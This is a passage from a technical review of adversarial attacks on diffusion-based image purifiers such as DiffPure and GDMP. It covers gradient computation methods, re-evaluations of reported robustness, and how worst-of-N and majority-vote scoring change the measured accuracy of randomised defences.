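Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 and found the trade-off they expected. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, and robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The best setting was about 0.1 for l-infinity attacks, 0.075 for l2 attacks and 0.15 for spatial attacks. (One passage of the paper gives the first two values the other way round, but that contradicts its main results and its conclusion that the l2 attack perturbs images least.)

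The choice of sampler made a much larger difference. Nie and colleagues purified the same images with the same diffusion model in three ways:

- With the random reverse process, clean accuracy was 89.02% and robust accuracy 70.64%.
- With a deterministic reverse process, clean accuracy was 90.79% and robust accuracy 39.86%.
- With Langevin dynamics, using only the score for clean images, clean accuracy was 87.36% and robust accuracy 38.54%.

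*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* suggested that Langevin dynamics does badly because the score for clean images is unreliable on perturbed ones, and that the deterministic process does badly because it has too little randomness. The deterministic purifier still adds random noise at the start, so the 31-point gap between it and DiffPure comes from the fresh noise that DiffPure adds at each reverse step.

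This noise may make the defended system more robust, or it may make the gradients so noisy that the attack misses adversarial examples. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped falling once they averaged gradients over five runs for l-infinity attacks and 20 for spatial ones. This is some evidence against the second possibility, but averaging wouldn't correct an error that is the same in every run.

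### Guided purification: GDMP

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) developed a similar purifier, GDMP, in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*. It changes the basic procedure in two ways to ease the trade-off in choosing $t^*$.

GDMP purifies the image several times with little noise each time, so that later passes can remove what earlier ones left. On CIFAR-10, for example, it used four passes, each with 36 steps out of 1,000 and a noise level of about 0.12 per value. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better than a single pass with more noise. With too many passes, however, the image drifts from the original and accuracy falls again.

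To limit the drift, they added guidance, which pulls the reverse process towards the input. Let $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ be the input with the noise for step $t$ added, and let $D$ measure the difference between two images, for example as mean squared error. Each reverse step normally draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. GDMP shifts the mean to

$$\mu - s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D\big(x_t, x_t^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

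The adversarial image differs little from the clean one in its pixel values, so an image close to the adversarial one is also close to the clean one.

The difficulty is that the target of this pull contains the perturbation. For the mean squared error over $n$ values, the pull is proportional to

$$-\nabla_{x_t} D = \frac{2}{n}\big(x_t^{\text{adv}} - x_t\big), \qquad x_t^{\text{adv}} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

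so every step pushes the image a little in the direction of $\delta$. Wang and colleagues warn that strong guidance would preserve the perturbation. They therefore set the strength $s_t$ in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,/\,(\epsilon\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Guidance is then strong while there is a lot of noise and fades as the noise disappears.

This rule compares the noise with the perturbation at a single pixel value. As the worked example showed, a perturbation that is small at each value can stand out over the whole image, so heavy noise doesn't make the pull harmless. If the purifier draws new noise for $x_t^{\text{adv}}$ at every step, the noise also tends to cancel out over many steps, but the perturbation doesn't because it is the same each time.

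*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (Wu, Ye and Gu, 2022), a small student project, started the reverse process from pure noise, so the input could affect the result only through guidance. Accuracy under a weak PGD attack was still 91.41%. If guidance alone can convey enough of a photograph to identify its class, it may also convey an attacker's perturbation.

When Wu and colleagues made the sampling deterministic, accuracy fell to 10.03%, and they took this as evidence that randomness protects against attacks. A likelier explanation is that deterministic sampling removes the guidance, because it sets the variance $\Sigma$ to zero and the formula multiplies the guidance term by $\Sigma$. Without guidance, the purifier produces an image unrelated to the input, so the classifier's accuracy falls to chance, which is about 10% with ten classes.

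GDMP's best-known result is 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without guidance it scored 88.74%, so guidance added little. Both figures, and its 70.94% on ImageNet at 4/255, come from PGD attacks on the classifier alone. Yoon and colleagues' ADP had scored 80.24% in the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, but far less once Croce and colleagues attacked it directly. Against BPDA and EOT, GDMP scored 79.57% with two passes of 50 steps, close to DiffPure's 81.40% under a similar attack. Both results are weak evidence of robustness, because later evaluations with better gradients found much lower accuracies for both purifiers.

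## Computing gradients through a diffusion purifier

DiffPure's robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 depended on gradients that Nie and colleagues had approximated numerically. In 2023 two groups attacked the same purifier with better gradients and measured about 47%, far below the 65.24% of the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had seemed to beat.

### Why the gradient takes so much memory

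Let $h_k$ be the denoising step that turns the image $x_k$ into the slightly cleaner $x_{k-1}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss passes back through the steps one at a time:

$$\nabla_{x_k} L = \Big(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_{k-1}} L.$$

To apply one of these factors, backpropagation needs the output of every layer of the diffusion network at that step. It normally keeps these outputs from the forward run, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of network calls. DiffPure makes 100 calls at its usual CIFAR-10 setting.

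*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured the memory needed to compute gradients for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Five denoising steps took 14.5 GB, 20 steps took 38.8 GB, and 30 steps did not fit on a 49 GB graphics card. If the trend continued, 100 steps would take about 170 GB. Smaller batches need less memory but slow down an attack that is already slow. PGD with 200 steps, averaging over 20 purifications at each step, needs 4,000 gradients per image. For DiffPure, that means 400,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes through the diffusion network.

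Attackers can avoid the memory requirement in four ways. The table shows what each needs to compute one gradient through DiffPure's 100 steps, with ordinary backpropagation for comparison.

| Method | Steps held in memory | Network calls, forwards and backwards | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | 100 | 100 and 100 | Rounding |
| BPDA | None | 100 and 0 | The identity replaces the purifier's Jacobian |
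| Adjoint method | 1 | 200 and 100 | The solver may not retrace the purifier's path |
| Surrogate process with 20 steps | 20 | 20 and 20 | The gradient belongs to a shorter purifier |
| Checkpointing | 1, plus 100 stored images | 200 and 100 | Rounding |

BPDA needs the least memory because it never differentiates through the purifier. Most developers of diffusion purifiers considered BPDA the strongest white-box attack, as Lee and Kim (2023) note in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

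### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a continuous equation instead of a chain of steps. Suppose first that the process is deterministic and follows $dx/dt = f(x,t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$, written $a(t)$, then follows an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a.$$

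The calculation starts from the purified image at time 0, where backpropagation through the classifier gives $a(0)$. A numerical solver then integrates both equations together from time 0 to $t^*$, recovering the intermediate images and keeping only one network call in memory at a time. For DiffPure's random reverse process, the solver reuses the random numbers from the forward run. The equation for $a$ has no noise term because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the image.

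The result is exact if the steps are infinitely small. With finite steps, the solver doesn't exactly retrace its path when it runs backwards. For example, ten steps of Euler's method on $dx/dt = -x$, with a step size of 0.1, go from $x = 1$ to 0.349, but ten steps back end at 0.904 instead of 1. When this happens with a diffusion model, the method computes the network's derivative at images that the purifier never produced.

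Lee and Kim measured how much adjoint gradients weaken an attack, using a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The purifier and the step size were the same in both tests, so the gradient alone accounts for the difference. About half of the images that seemed safe under the adjoint attack had adversarial examples that it missed.

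The method isn't always this poor. Nie and colleagues' own attack had reduced the robust accuracy of a deterministic version of DiffPure to 39.86%. But the size of the error depends on the solver and its steps, and an attacker can't tell how large it is from the attack's result.

The same error affected the evaluation of SODEF, which also used adjoint gradients. SODEF adjusts the classifier's internal features by solving a differential equation, rather than purifying images. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on the classifier without SODEF and measured 53.69% accuracy. With SODEF, accuracy appeared to rise to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but it actually fell to 49.28% when the attack used ordinary backpropagation.

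### Attacking a shorter purifier

Lee and Kim proposed an alternative called the surrogate process, in which the attacker uses the defender's diffusion network to build a shorter purifier. This is possible because the network can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Against DiffPure, they used steps of 0.005 instead of 0.001, which reduced the number of network calls from 100 to 20. They ran PGD on this shorter purifier with ordinary backpropagation, then tested the resulting adversarial images on the real DiffPure.

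Using fewer steps in the surrogate weakens the attack. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% with 20 steps in the surrogate, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. Even with four steps, the surrogate's exact gradient gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method's approximate gradient of the full 100-step purifier, which left accuracy at 74.38%.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet relied on the same principle, that purifiers trained for the same task share weaknesses. Here the copy uses the same trained network as the purifier under attack. Lee and Kim found that the sampler hardly mattered either. They used gradients from deterministic DDIM sampling to attack purifiers that used random DDPM sampling, and vice versa. Accuracy under these attacks was only 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than with gradients from the matching sampler.

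### Gradient checkpointing

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient of the full purifier with little memory. The forward run stores only the image after each step and discards the network's internal outputs. The backward run goes through the steps in reverse order. For each step, it loads the stored image that the step started from, reruns the network to recover the internal outputs, passes the gradient back through the step, and frees the memory.

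For one CIFAR-10 input, 100 stored images take about 1.2 MB. The adjoint method requires as many network calls as checkpointing, so it saves only this memory.

Kang and colleagues applied checkpointing, already used to train deep networks, to diffusion purifiers. At 20 steps, it cut memory from 38.8 GB to 2.8 GB, while the time per gradient rose from 1.80 to 1.82 seconds. At 1,000 steps, a gradient took 3.9 GB and 86 seconds. At that speed, a PGD attack on a 100-step purifier, with 4,000 gradients for each of 512 images, would take about 13 days on one GPU. The attack must also be implemented correctly. Each repeated step has to use the same random noise as the original, and in 2025 researchers found implementation errors in earlier attacks.

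### Four purifiers re-tested

Lee and Kim used direct gradients, from the purifier itself or from a surrogate, to re-test four purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For ADP, DiffPure and GDMP, they ran PGD for 200 steps on a fixed sample of 512 images, with EOT over 20 purifications at each step. The fourth purifier, DISCO, estimates the clean colour of each pixel with a network that is not a diffusion model. Because DISCO is deterministic, they used the standard version of AutoAttack.

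| Purifier | BPDA | Direct gradients | Where the gradients came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% | All steps of the purifier (at most eight) |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% | A surrogate with 20 steps instead of 100 |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | A surrogate with four passes of six steps instead of 36 |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% | The whole purifier |

With 512 images, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, much smaller than any of these drops. ADP's result also agrees with the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues measured a year earlier. DISCO's result is harder to excuse because the attack needed no new technique. Its developers tested it with BPDA in 2022, although they could have differentiated through the whole network. Athalye and Carlini had broken the guided denoiser that way four years earlier.

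GDMP shows how much a poor gradient can mislead a developer who uses it to choose between designs. Lee and Kim compared an unguided version, one guided towards the input by mean squared error, and one guided by SSIM, which measures structural similarity between images.

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
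| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, and SSIM guidance seems the best choice because it is the most accurate on clean images. Attacks with direct gradients show that SSIM guidance removes nearly all the robustness. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the gradient was too poor to find one, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to check the gradient separately, for example by comparing it with ordinary backpropagation on a version of the purifier with few enough steps to allow it.

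The re-test also contradicted Nie and colleagues' report that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim put a five-step diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier that scored 69.03% by itself, and the score fell to 58.24% with 100 of the 1,000 noising steps and to 52.97% with 200. A second adversarially trained classifier's score fell from 55.32% to 54.02% with 100 noising steps and to 51.52% with 200.

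### Why PGD beat AutoAttack

Better gradients account for only part of DiffPure's fall. Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack, and Lee and Kim got their lowest figures with PGD and EOT. The four combinations for DiffPure are:

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

The 70.64% figure comes from a different experiment, by Nie and colleagues. PGD was no better than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but almost 17 points better with surrogate gradients. For ADP the difference was 26 points (33.48% against 59.53%).

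Lee and Kim say only that AutoAttack may not suit random defences. They also ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, so some of the difference may be due to the longer search. But randomness probably matters too. AutoAttack's main search halves its step size when the loss stops improving. If the purifier is random, the measured loss fluctuates by chance, and the search may shorten its steps too early or keep an image that only happened to score well. PGD with a fixed step size doesn't react to these fluctuations.

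AutoAttack also stops working on an image once one of its attacks has produced a wrong label. If the defended system mislabels an image in 10% of runs, an attack that checks 20 runs has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error, but a new run would still give the right label 90% of the time. For this reason, the attack by Kang and colleagues keeps optimising images that the system has already mislabelled once.

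Two of Lee and Kim's results fit this explanation. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack widened as the purifier added more noise. On a deterministic, adversarially trained network, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 63.38%, compared with 66.01% under PGD.

### Why the identity fits filters and JPEG but not diffusion purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) investigated why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers by mapping how different purifiers change a clean image. An averaging filter, a Gaussian filter and JPEG compression largely preserved the image's structure. The diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes even though the image had no perturbation to remove.

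The identity function can safely replace a purifier in the backward pass only if the purifier barely changes its input. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, but its output stays close enough to its input for the identity to approximate it. A diffusion purifier replaces fine detail with new detail, so the identity is not a safe substitute for it.

BPDA broke PixelDefend, which could also move pixels further than the attacker could, so the maps don't prove that BPDA must fail. A more specific reason for it to fail is that the identity assumes 100% of a perturbation gets through the purifier in every direction, while in the Gaussian example an ideal DiffPure let through between 0.1% and 90%, depending on the direction. BPDA therefore uses much of the budget on changes that the purifier will erase.

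Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared attacks on 500 photographs like those in ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255. They computed every perturbation on one surrogate, a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and tested the resulting images on other purifiers. The table shows the share of images that each attack made the system mislabel, so a higher figure means a weaker defence. The last five purifiers use diffusion models.

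| Purifier under test | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT, real gradient of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Comparing along the rows is fairer, because comparing down a column mixes the quality of the gradient with the strength of each purifier. Replacing the identity with the surrogate's real gradient added 14 to 28 points against the filters and JPEG, and 27 to 48 points against the diffusion purifiers. The ranges overlap slightly because the increase was a little smaller against SSNI than against JPEG. Both attacks ran the surrogate forwards, so the experiment doesn't show how BPDA would do with each purifier's own output. Still, the real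 gradient made the attack on DiffPure four times as successful with the same surrogate and budget.

### DiffAttack and its extra loss

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with a new loss. They were concerned that a gradient could vanish or explode on its way through the thousands of layers between the classifier and the input. They therefore added a loss at intermediate steps, from which the gradient has a shorter way to travel. Let $x_t$ be the noised image at time $t$ on the way up to $t^*$, and $x'_t$ the partly denoised image at the same time on the way down. DiffAttack maximises

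$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The new term pushes the purifier away from an accurate reconstruction, in the hope that a badly reconstructed image is easier to misclassify.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, and with a larger classifier from 71.29% to 45.31%. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell from 78.58% to 64.06%. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had left accuracy at 79.45% under that budget, so their figure was probably much too high. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 40.93–44.39% to 28.13–32.81%, depending on the classifier. For all three ImageNet classifiers, DiffPure's accuracy is now below that of the best adversarially trained network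 that Nie and colleagues listed for the same architecture.

The new loss probably contributed little to this. Kang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem that bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of $\tilde{x}_t$ and $\tilde{x}'_t$, the noised and denoised versions of an adversarial image. The bound contains a term that grows with the largest possible length of the score. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, that length is at least about 170 (noise of length 55 divided by its scale of 0.32), which makes the bound for the fully purified image about 80. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about whether the loss helps.

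The experiment on the loss is also inconclusive. Accuracy was 54.69% with $\lambda = 0.1$, 46.88% with $\lambda = 1$ and 53.12% with $\lambda = 10$, but Kang and colleagues give no result for $\lambda = 0$, which would show what the attack achieves without the new term. The sample may also have been small. Kang and colleagues say they used 512 images and averaged over three random seeds, but these three figures, and all nine of DiffAttack's results in the main comparison with DiffPure, are rounded multiples of 1/64, which would be very unlikely with 512 images. If the sample was 64 images, $\lambda = 1$, the best value for the attack, beat $\lambda = 0.1$ by five images and $\lambda = 10$ by four.

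Results from other attacks cast doubt on the benefit of the extra loss. Lee and Kim reduced the same purifier's accuracy to 46.84% with the ordinary classification loss alone, though with twice as many attack steps. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the misclassification rate was 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points lower under DiffAttack than under plain PGD with EOT on each of the five diffusion purifiers. They measured transfer from a surrogate and were themselves proposing the plain attack, so their comparison doesn't settle how the loss performs in a direct attack. Still, the large drop in DiffPure's accuracy appears with and without the extra loss, and the most likely cause is the better gradient that both 2023 attacks used.

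## Repeated attempts, majority votes and low-frequency attacks

The 2023 attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 47%. Until then, most tests of diffusion purifiers had purified each finished adversarial image only once. DiffPure draws fresh noise every time, so the classifier may label the same image correctly after one run and wrongly after the next. The system's measured robustness therefore depends on how many runs the tester makes and how the tester combines the results.

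### Three ways to score a random purifier

Let $e$ be the probability that one run of the purifier, with fresh random numbers, makes the classifier mislabel a given adversarial image. For a deterministic defence $e$ is either 0 or 1, and a single run is enough to find out. For a random purifier $e$ can lie anywhere in between, and evaluators turn it into an accuracy in three ways:

- *Single-run accuracy* uses one run per image. An image contributes $1-e$ on average.
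- *Worst-of-N accuracy* uses $N$ runs and counts the image as a failure if any of them gives a wrong label. An image contributes $(1-e)^N$.
- *Majority-vote accuracy* uses $N$ runs and takes the most common label as the system's answer. If the wrong runs all agree on one label, the image fails when more than half of the runs err.

These can differ enormously for the same image. Suppose $e$ is 10%. An attacker with ten independent tries gets at least one error 65% of the time, but six or more of ten runs go wrong only about 0.015% of the time:

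$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%, \qquad \sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.015\%.$$

Voting helps the defender only while $e$ is below one half. At $e = 60\%$, a vote over 128 runs gives the wrong label about 99% of the time.

Single-run accuracy suits a system that processes each image once. Worst-of-$N$ accuracy suits a face-recognition login that locks the account after $N$ failures, where the attacker needs only one success. A spam filter has no such lock, so a spammer can send the same picture repeatedly. The filter then eventually fails for any $e$ above zero, and at $e = 0.1\%$ the spammer has an even chance of success within 693 attempts. Majority-vote accuracy applies to a different defence, in which the defender must purify every input $N$ times. The spammer can keep trying against the vote too, but at 0.015% per attempt, an even chance of success takes about 4,700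 attempts.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) conclude that white-box defences should avoid randomness when possible. They argue that a randomised defence can be less secure once deployed than its deterministic counterpart, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by becoming deterministic. A purifier with fixed noise would give a persistent attacker the same answer each time they submitted the same input. But a white-box attacker could optimise against that fixed noise, so the purifier would have to be robust without relying on randomness.

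### DiffHammer: ten runs at every step

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) built worst-of-N scoring into an attack on diffusion purifiers, usually with $N = 10$. This scoring lowers accuracy even without an attack. On clean CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's average single-run accuracy was 90.98%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.56%. A worst-of-ten figure under attack should be compared with 76.56%, because the purifier's ordinary mistakes account for about 14 points of the drop from 90.98%.

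At a budget of 8/255, 46.3% of the attacked images gave mixed results with DiffPure, failing in some of the ten runs but not in all. Single-run scoring put the robust accuracy at 59.6%, and requiring ten correct runs reduced it to 41.7%. (One sentence of the paper attaches these two values the other way round, which contradicts its own claim that a single run overestimates robustness.)

Wang, Fu and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ attempts needs at least $M$ runs. This is because the average of any statistic computed from $N$ runs is a polynomial in the error rate $e$ of degree at most $N$, while the chance of survival, $(1-e)^M$, has degree $M$. The obvious estimate, which substitutes the observed error rate for $e$, is too high on average when $N$ is smaller than $M$. With one run, it averages $1-e$ rather than $(1-e)^M$.

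Wang, Fu and colleagues designed their attack because they suspected that EOT, which averages gradients over many runs, may have a weakness. Suppose half of the runs can be fooled only by brightening a patch of the image, and the other half only by darkening it. The two gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the patch alone and fools neither half, although it could have fooled one completely. They call this the gradient dilemma. They therefore separate the vulnerable group, which is the largest set of possible runs that a single perturbation can fool together, from the rest.

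The attacker doesn't know which runs belong to the vulnerable group, so the attack alternates between two tasks. It first estimates a weight $q_i$ for each sampled run, the probability that this run belongs to the group. It then updates the perturbation with the weighted gradients. To save time, it adds up the classifier's gradients at the $N$ purified images and sends the total back through only one representative run:

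$$\sum_i q_i\, J_i^\top \nabla L_i \;\approx\; \hat{J}^\top \sum_i q_i \nabla L_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of run $i$ and $\hat J$ that of the representative. BPDA would put the identity in place of $\hat J$. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, the attack left DiffPure with 35.16% worst-of-ten accuracy, compared with 41.02% for PGD with EOT, and came close to its best result in 26 steps instead of 114.

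### Four errors in the gradient code

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) accepted the case against single-run scoring but argued that the gradients were still wrong. Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the repeated steps match the original ones, and the paper found four recurring problems in how attackers had implemented it.

Earlier attacks averaged gradients over too few runs, only 10 to 20. On a CIFAR-10 image purified by DiffPure, the average kept getting noticeably more stable up to about 64 runs. Kassis and colleagues' code purifies up to 128 copies of an image at once. On one GPU, each gradient takes 53 seconds with 128 copies and 17 seconds with one, so running 128 copies in sequence would take about 41 times as long as running them together.

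*Mismatched time steps.* A widely used software library for such equations stores times in a format that rounds slightly differently from ordinary numbers. If the checkpointing code ignores this, it calls the score network at slightly different times during the backward pass. For one test image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual noise level. This measurement doesn't establish Kassis and colleagues' claim that the faulty gradient is then nearly orthogonal to the correct one, because a faulty gradient close to zero, or one of the right length pointing 60 degrees off, would give an error of the same size.

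Failing to replay the same randomness when computing gradients is almost harmless in DiffPure. Each step adds its noise after the network has run, so the derivative of the step doesn't depend on which noise was drawn. It matters for purifiers such as GDMP, whose guidance target itself contains random noise.

In GDMP, the input is both the starting point of the purification and the target that guides every step. Earlier code differentiated through only the starting point and ignored the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

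MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a target for guidance, so attack code that ignores guidance gets no useful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients in their attack, they measured robust accuracy of 2.73% for the worst of 128 runs and 25.78% for a majority vote.

How much the corrections strengthen the attack on DiffPure depends on which earlier attack is used for comparison. Yiming Liu and colleagues, who had also tried to compute exact gradients, measured a single-run accuracy of 62.11%, and the corrected code lowered this to 48.05%. But the two attacks of 2023 had already lowered accuracy to about 47%, which would be hard to explain if their gradients had been useless. The corrected attack used only ten steps, though, far fewer than either of them. On GDMP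 it lowered accuracy to 19.53%, compared with 24.53% using Lee and Kim's shorter surrogate purifier.

### 48%, 39% and 17%

The most quoted results for DiffPure at 8/255 come from different experiments. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack on 256 images each time, but varied the classifier, attack length and scoring rule. WideResNet-70-16 is a deeper and wider version of WideResNet-28-10.

| Scoring rule | Classifier | Attack steps | Runs per gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
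|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 128 | 89.46% | 48.05% |
| Worst of 20, final image only | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 10 | 89.46% | 30.86% |
| One run | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 89.06% | 35.16% |
| Worst of 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 89.06% | 17.19% |
| Majority of 10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| Majority of 128 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% |

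The paper also reports the 35.16% in the third row, and the 8.59% for GDMP, for a different test of this classifier, with 20 attack steps and 20 final runs. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures in one table may have been copied from the other.

Even a single set of adversarial images could produce scores close to 48%, 39% and 17%. Suppose that of 100 attacked images, 17 never fail, 12 fail in 20% of runs and 71 fail in 70% of runs. Single-run accuracy is then $17 + 12\times0.8 + 71\times0.3$, or about 48%. Worst-of-ten accuracy is about 18%, because almost every image that can fail does so at least once. A majority vote over ten runs gives about 40%, because it is right on nearly all of the 12 images but wrong on about 60 of the 71. These invented numbers show only that the three scores are compatible. In the real experiments, the change of classifier and the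 longer attack account for an unknown part of the difference.

Stopping rules also lower the results, because the long attacks stop as soon as an image meets the condition for failure. With 100 steps and ten runs at each, an image has up to 1,000 chances to produce the one error that worst-of-ten scoring requires. Small votes have the same problem. An image that fails in 30% of runs loses a vote of ten only 4.7% of the time, but if $e$ stayed at 30% throughout, it would have a 99% chance of losing at least one of 100 such votes. The defender draws new random numbers when the image arrives, and would usually label it correctly. The 39.45% may therefore underestimate accuracy under this attack, unless the attacker tests the finished image again with fresh runs. The 47.72% is more dependable, because a vote of 128 hardly ever gives the wrong label by chance at $e = 30\%$. It is also higher,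 even though the attack had better gradients. Chance failures in the smaller vote would explain this as well as the reason Kassis and colleagues give, which is that larger votes make the defence stronger.

DiffPure's worst-of-N accuracy did not fall with more runs. It was 17.19% with ten runs and 17.58% with 128, a difference of one image, although the paper describes a consistent decline. About a sixth of the images apparently have an error probability so close to zero that more runs don't help this attack. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues say that single runs overstate robustness and worst-of-N scoring understates it, and they recommend the majority vote.

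GDMP did worse. With the larger classifier, its worst-of-ten accuracy was 7.03%, and majority votes raised this to 16.80% with ten runs and 32.81% with 128. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight runs per image, DiffPure's worst-of-eight accuracy was 12.11% with WideResNet-50-2 and 21.09% with DeiT-S, and majority votes raised these to 29.69% and 32.81%. With DeiT-S, GDMP scored almost the same as DiffPure. All these majority-vote accuracies are below those that Nie and colleagues listed in 2022 for adversarially trained networks, which label an image in one pass. Purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128.

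*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on inputs to AI agents, has since adopted the majority vote. It also reports the mean score of the runs and the decision obtained by averaging their logits.

### Does the gradient dilemma exist?

Kassis and colleagues also used their corrected gradients to test DiffHammer and the extra loss from Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack. They had found that DiffHammer's code ran the purifier forwards in small steps but computed gradients as if it had taken larger steps, so the gradients were for the wrong images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255. The "plain" attack is PGD in the first column of accuracies and AutoAttack in the other two.

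| Purifier | Attack | Worst of 10, as first reported | Worst of 10, corrected | Majority of 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Plain | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Plain | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

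The corrected code strengthened every attack by 12 to 34 points. Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selection of vulnerable runs is unnecessary and can weaken the attack, citing the majority votes on GDMP, where accuracy was 25.39% with the selection and 16.80% without it. They dismiss its advantage in worst-of-ten scoring on DiffPure (10.16% against 17.19%) as random variation. The two gaps are 22 and 18 images out of 256, each a little over two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, so there seems little reason to accept one and dismiss the other. DiffHammer may be better at causing occasional errors with DiffPure and worse at causing consistent errors with GDMP. The evidence against DiffAttack's loss is clearer on ImageNet, where DeiT-S had a majority-vote accuracy of 42.21% under the attack with that loss and 32.81% under the plain attack.

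### What the theorem proves

*DiffBreak* opens with the theoretical claim that gradient attacks on a diffusion purifier effectively target the diffusion model and not the classifier. According to its theorem, an attack that follows the averaged gradient optimises the entire reverse process, "modifying" the score network's weights at each step so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong.

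The proof writes the gradient of the misclassification probability $Q(x)$ in two ways. Let $h(\hat x)$ be the probability the classifier gives to wrong labels for a purified image $\hat x$, and $p(\hat x \mid x)$ the probability density of that image when the input is $x$. Then

$$\nabla_x Q = \int h(\hat x)\, \nabla_x\, p(\hat x \mid x)\, d\hat x \;=\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x\, h(f_r(x))\big].$$

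In the integral, the classification of each possible output is fixed and the perturbation changes how likely each output is, whereas in the expectation, the random numbers $r$ are fixed and the perturbation changes the output they produce. An attacker can't compute the integral but can use EOT to estimate the expectation by running the purifier several times. Because the two are equal, EOT with exact gradients pushes the purifier's output distribution towards images that the classifier mislabels.

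That part is correct, and it is a valid objection to treating the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to get past. But it holds for any random pre-processing with a usable derivative, including a purifier that only adds Gaussian noise and has no network to steer. The score network's weights also don't change during an attack. The paper writes them as depending on $x$, which is a way of expressing that the network's output depends on its input.

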